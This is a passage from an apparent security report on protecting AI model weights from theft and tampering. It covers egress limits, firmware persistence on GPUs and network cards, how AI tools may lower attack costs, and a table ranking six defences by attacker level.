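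Limits on outgoing data make persistence more valuable to an attacker. At 1 Mb/s, the attacker has to keep access for 93 days to steal the weights, and during that time the company may well reinstall the host or change its passwords. An implant in flash could survive both. A company that adopts strict limits should therefore check its firmware at intervals shorter than the time a theft would take.

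### How AI changes the cost

AI tools may enable more groups to attack firmware. Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. Firmware has been protected partly because attacking it takes slow work that few people can do, such as working out an undocumented instruction set or comparing two versions of a firmware image to find an unannounced fix. AI agents are well suited to both tasks, and the public module for reading ConnectX-5 firmware gives them a useful starting point.

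AI still can't read properly encrypted firmware without the key, and it can't forge NVIDIA's signature. An attacker also needs hardware to test an exploit on, and a test that disables a B300 is expensive. AI's effect should therefore be greatest for network cards, which are cheaper than GPUs and run firmware that researchers have already been able to read.

The evidence from 2026 is less clear for firmware than for ordinary software, because NVIDIA's totals don't show how many flaws AI tools found. If AI finds more flaws, defenders will benefit too, as long as they install the fixes. But AI could shorten the time an attacker needs to exploit a disclosed flaw from months to days, while operators would still have to test updates and drain their servers.

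### Ranking the defences

The table ranks six defences against theft by how much protection each probably adds at a given level, where 1 means the most protection. The ranks apply to a company that already has the measures for the lower levels. They are judgements, and neighbouring ranks could easily change places.

| Defence | Opportunistic criminals (SL2) | Crime groups and insiders (SL3) | Standard state operations (SL4) | Top-priority state operations (SL5) |
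|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong logins and up-to-date host software | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Few people with access, and approval by two people for copying weights | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Site-wide limit on outgoing data, in separate hardware | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Firmware updates, anti-rollback and locked flash | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Confidential computing with attestation | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Firmware audits and physical inspection of devices | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

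The limit on outgoing data ranks first among defenses against state attackers because it works however the attacker got in. It protects the weights whether the attacker used a stolen password, an unknown flaw in the GSP or an implant installed in a factory, provided that the device enforcing the limit is sound and the attacker has no other way to get data out.

Confidential computing is most useful against an intruder or employee who has root on the host. It is less useful against a state's top-priority operation, because the state may know of an undisclosed flaw in the GPU's genuine firmware or have someone who can open the server. It is also difficult to run. VentureBeat reported on a survey by the market research company IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology. The survey found that only 18% of organisations had it in production, and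 84% of respondents reported difficulty validating attestation.

Firmware updates rank higher at SL4 than at SL5 because they stop attacks on known flaws, which even state groups often use, while the most capable states can also find flaws that the vendor doesn't know about. Audits might find some of those unknown flaws first. Restricting access moves back up the ranking at SL5 because a state can bribe or threaten the few employees who have it.

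The order of priority is different for tampering, because limiting outgoing data adds almost no protection. Confidential computing and firmware checks become the most important device-level defences against a state attacker, along with regular checks of the weights and the model's answers.

The ranks also do not reflect cost. Locking flash writes, tightening IOMMU settings where performance allows and installing firmware updates require no new hardware. A company can do all three while it is still working on SL2, long before it can afford a source-code audit or a network redesign around a strict limit.
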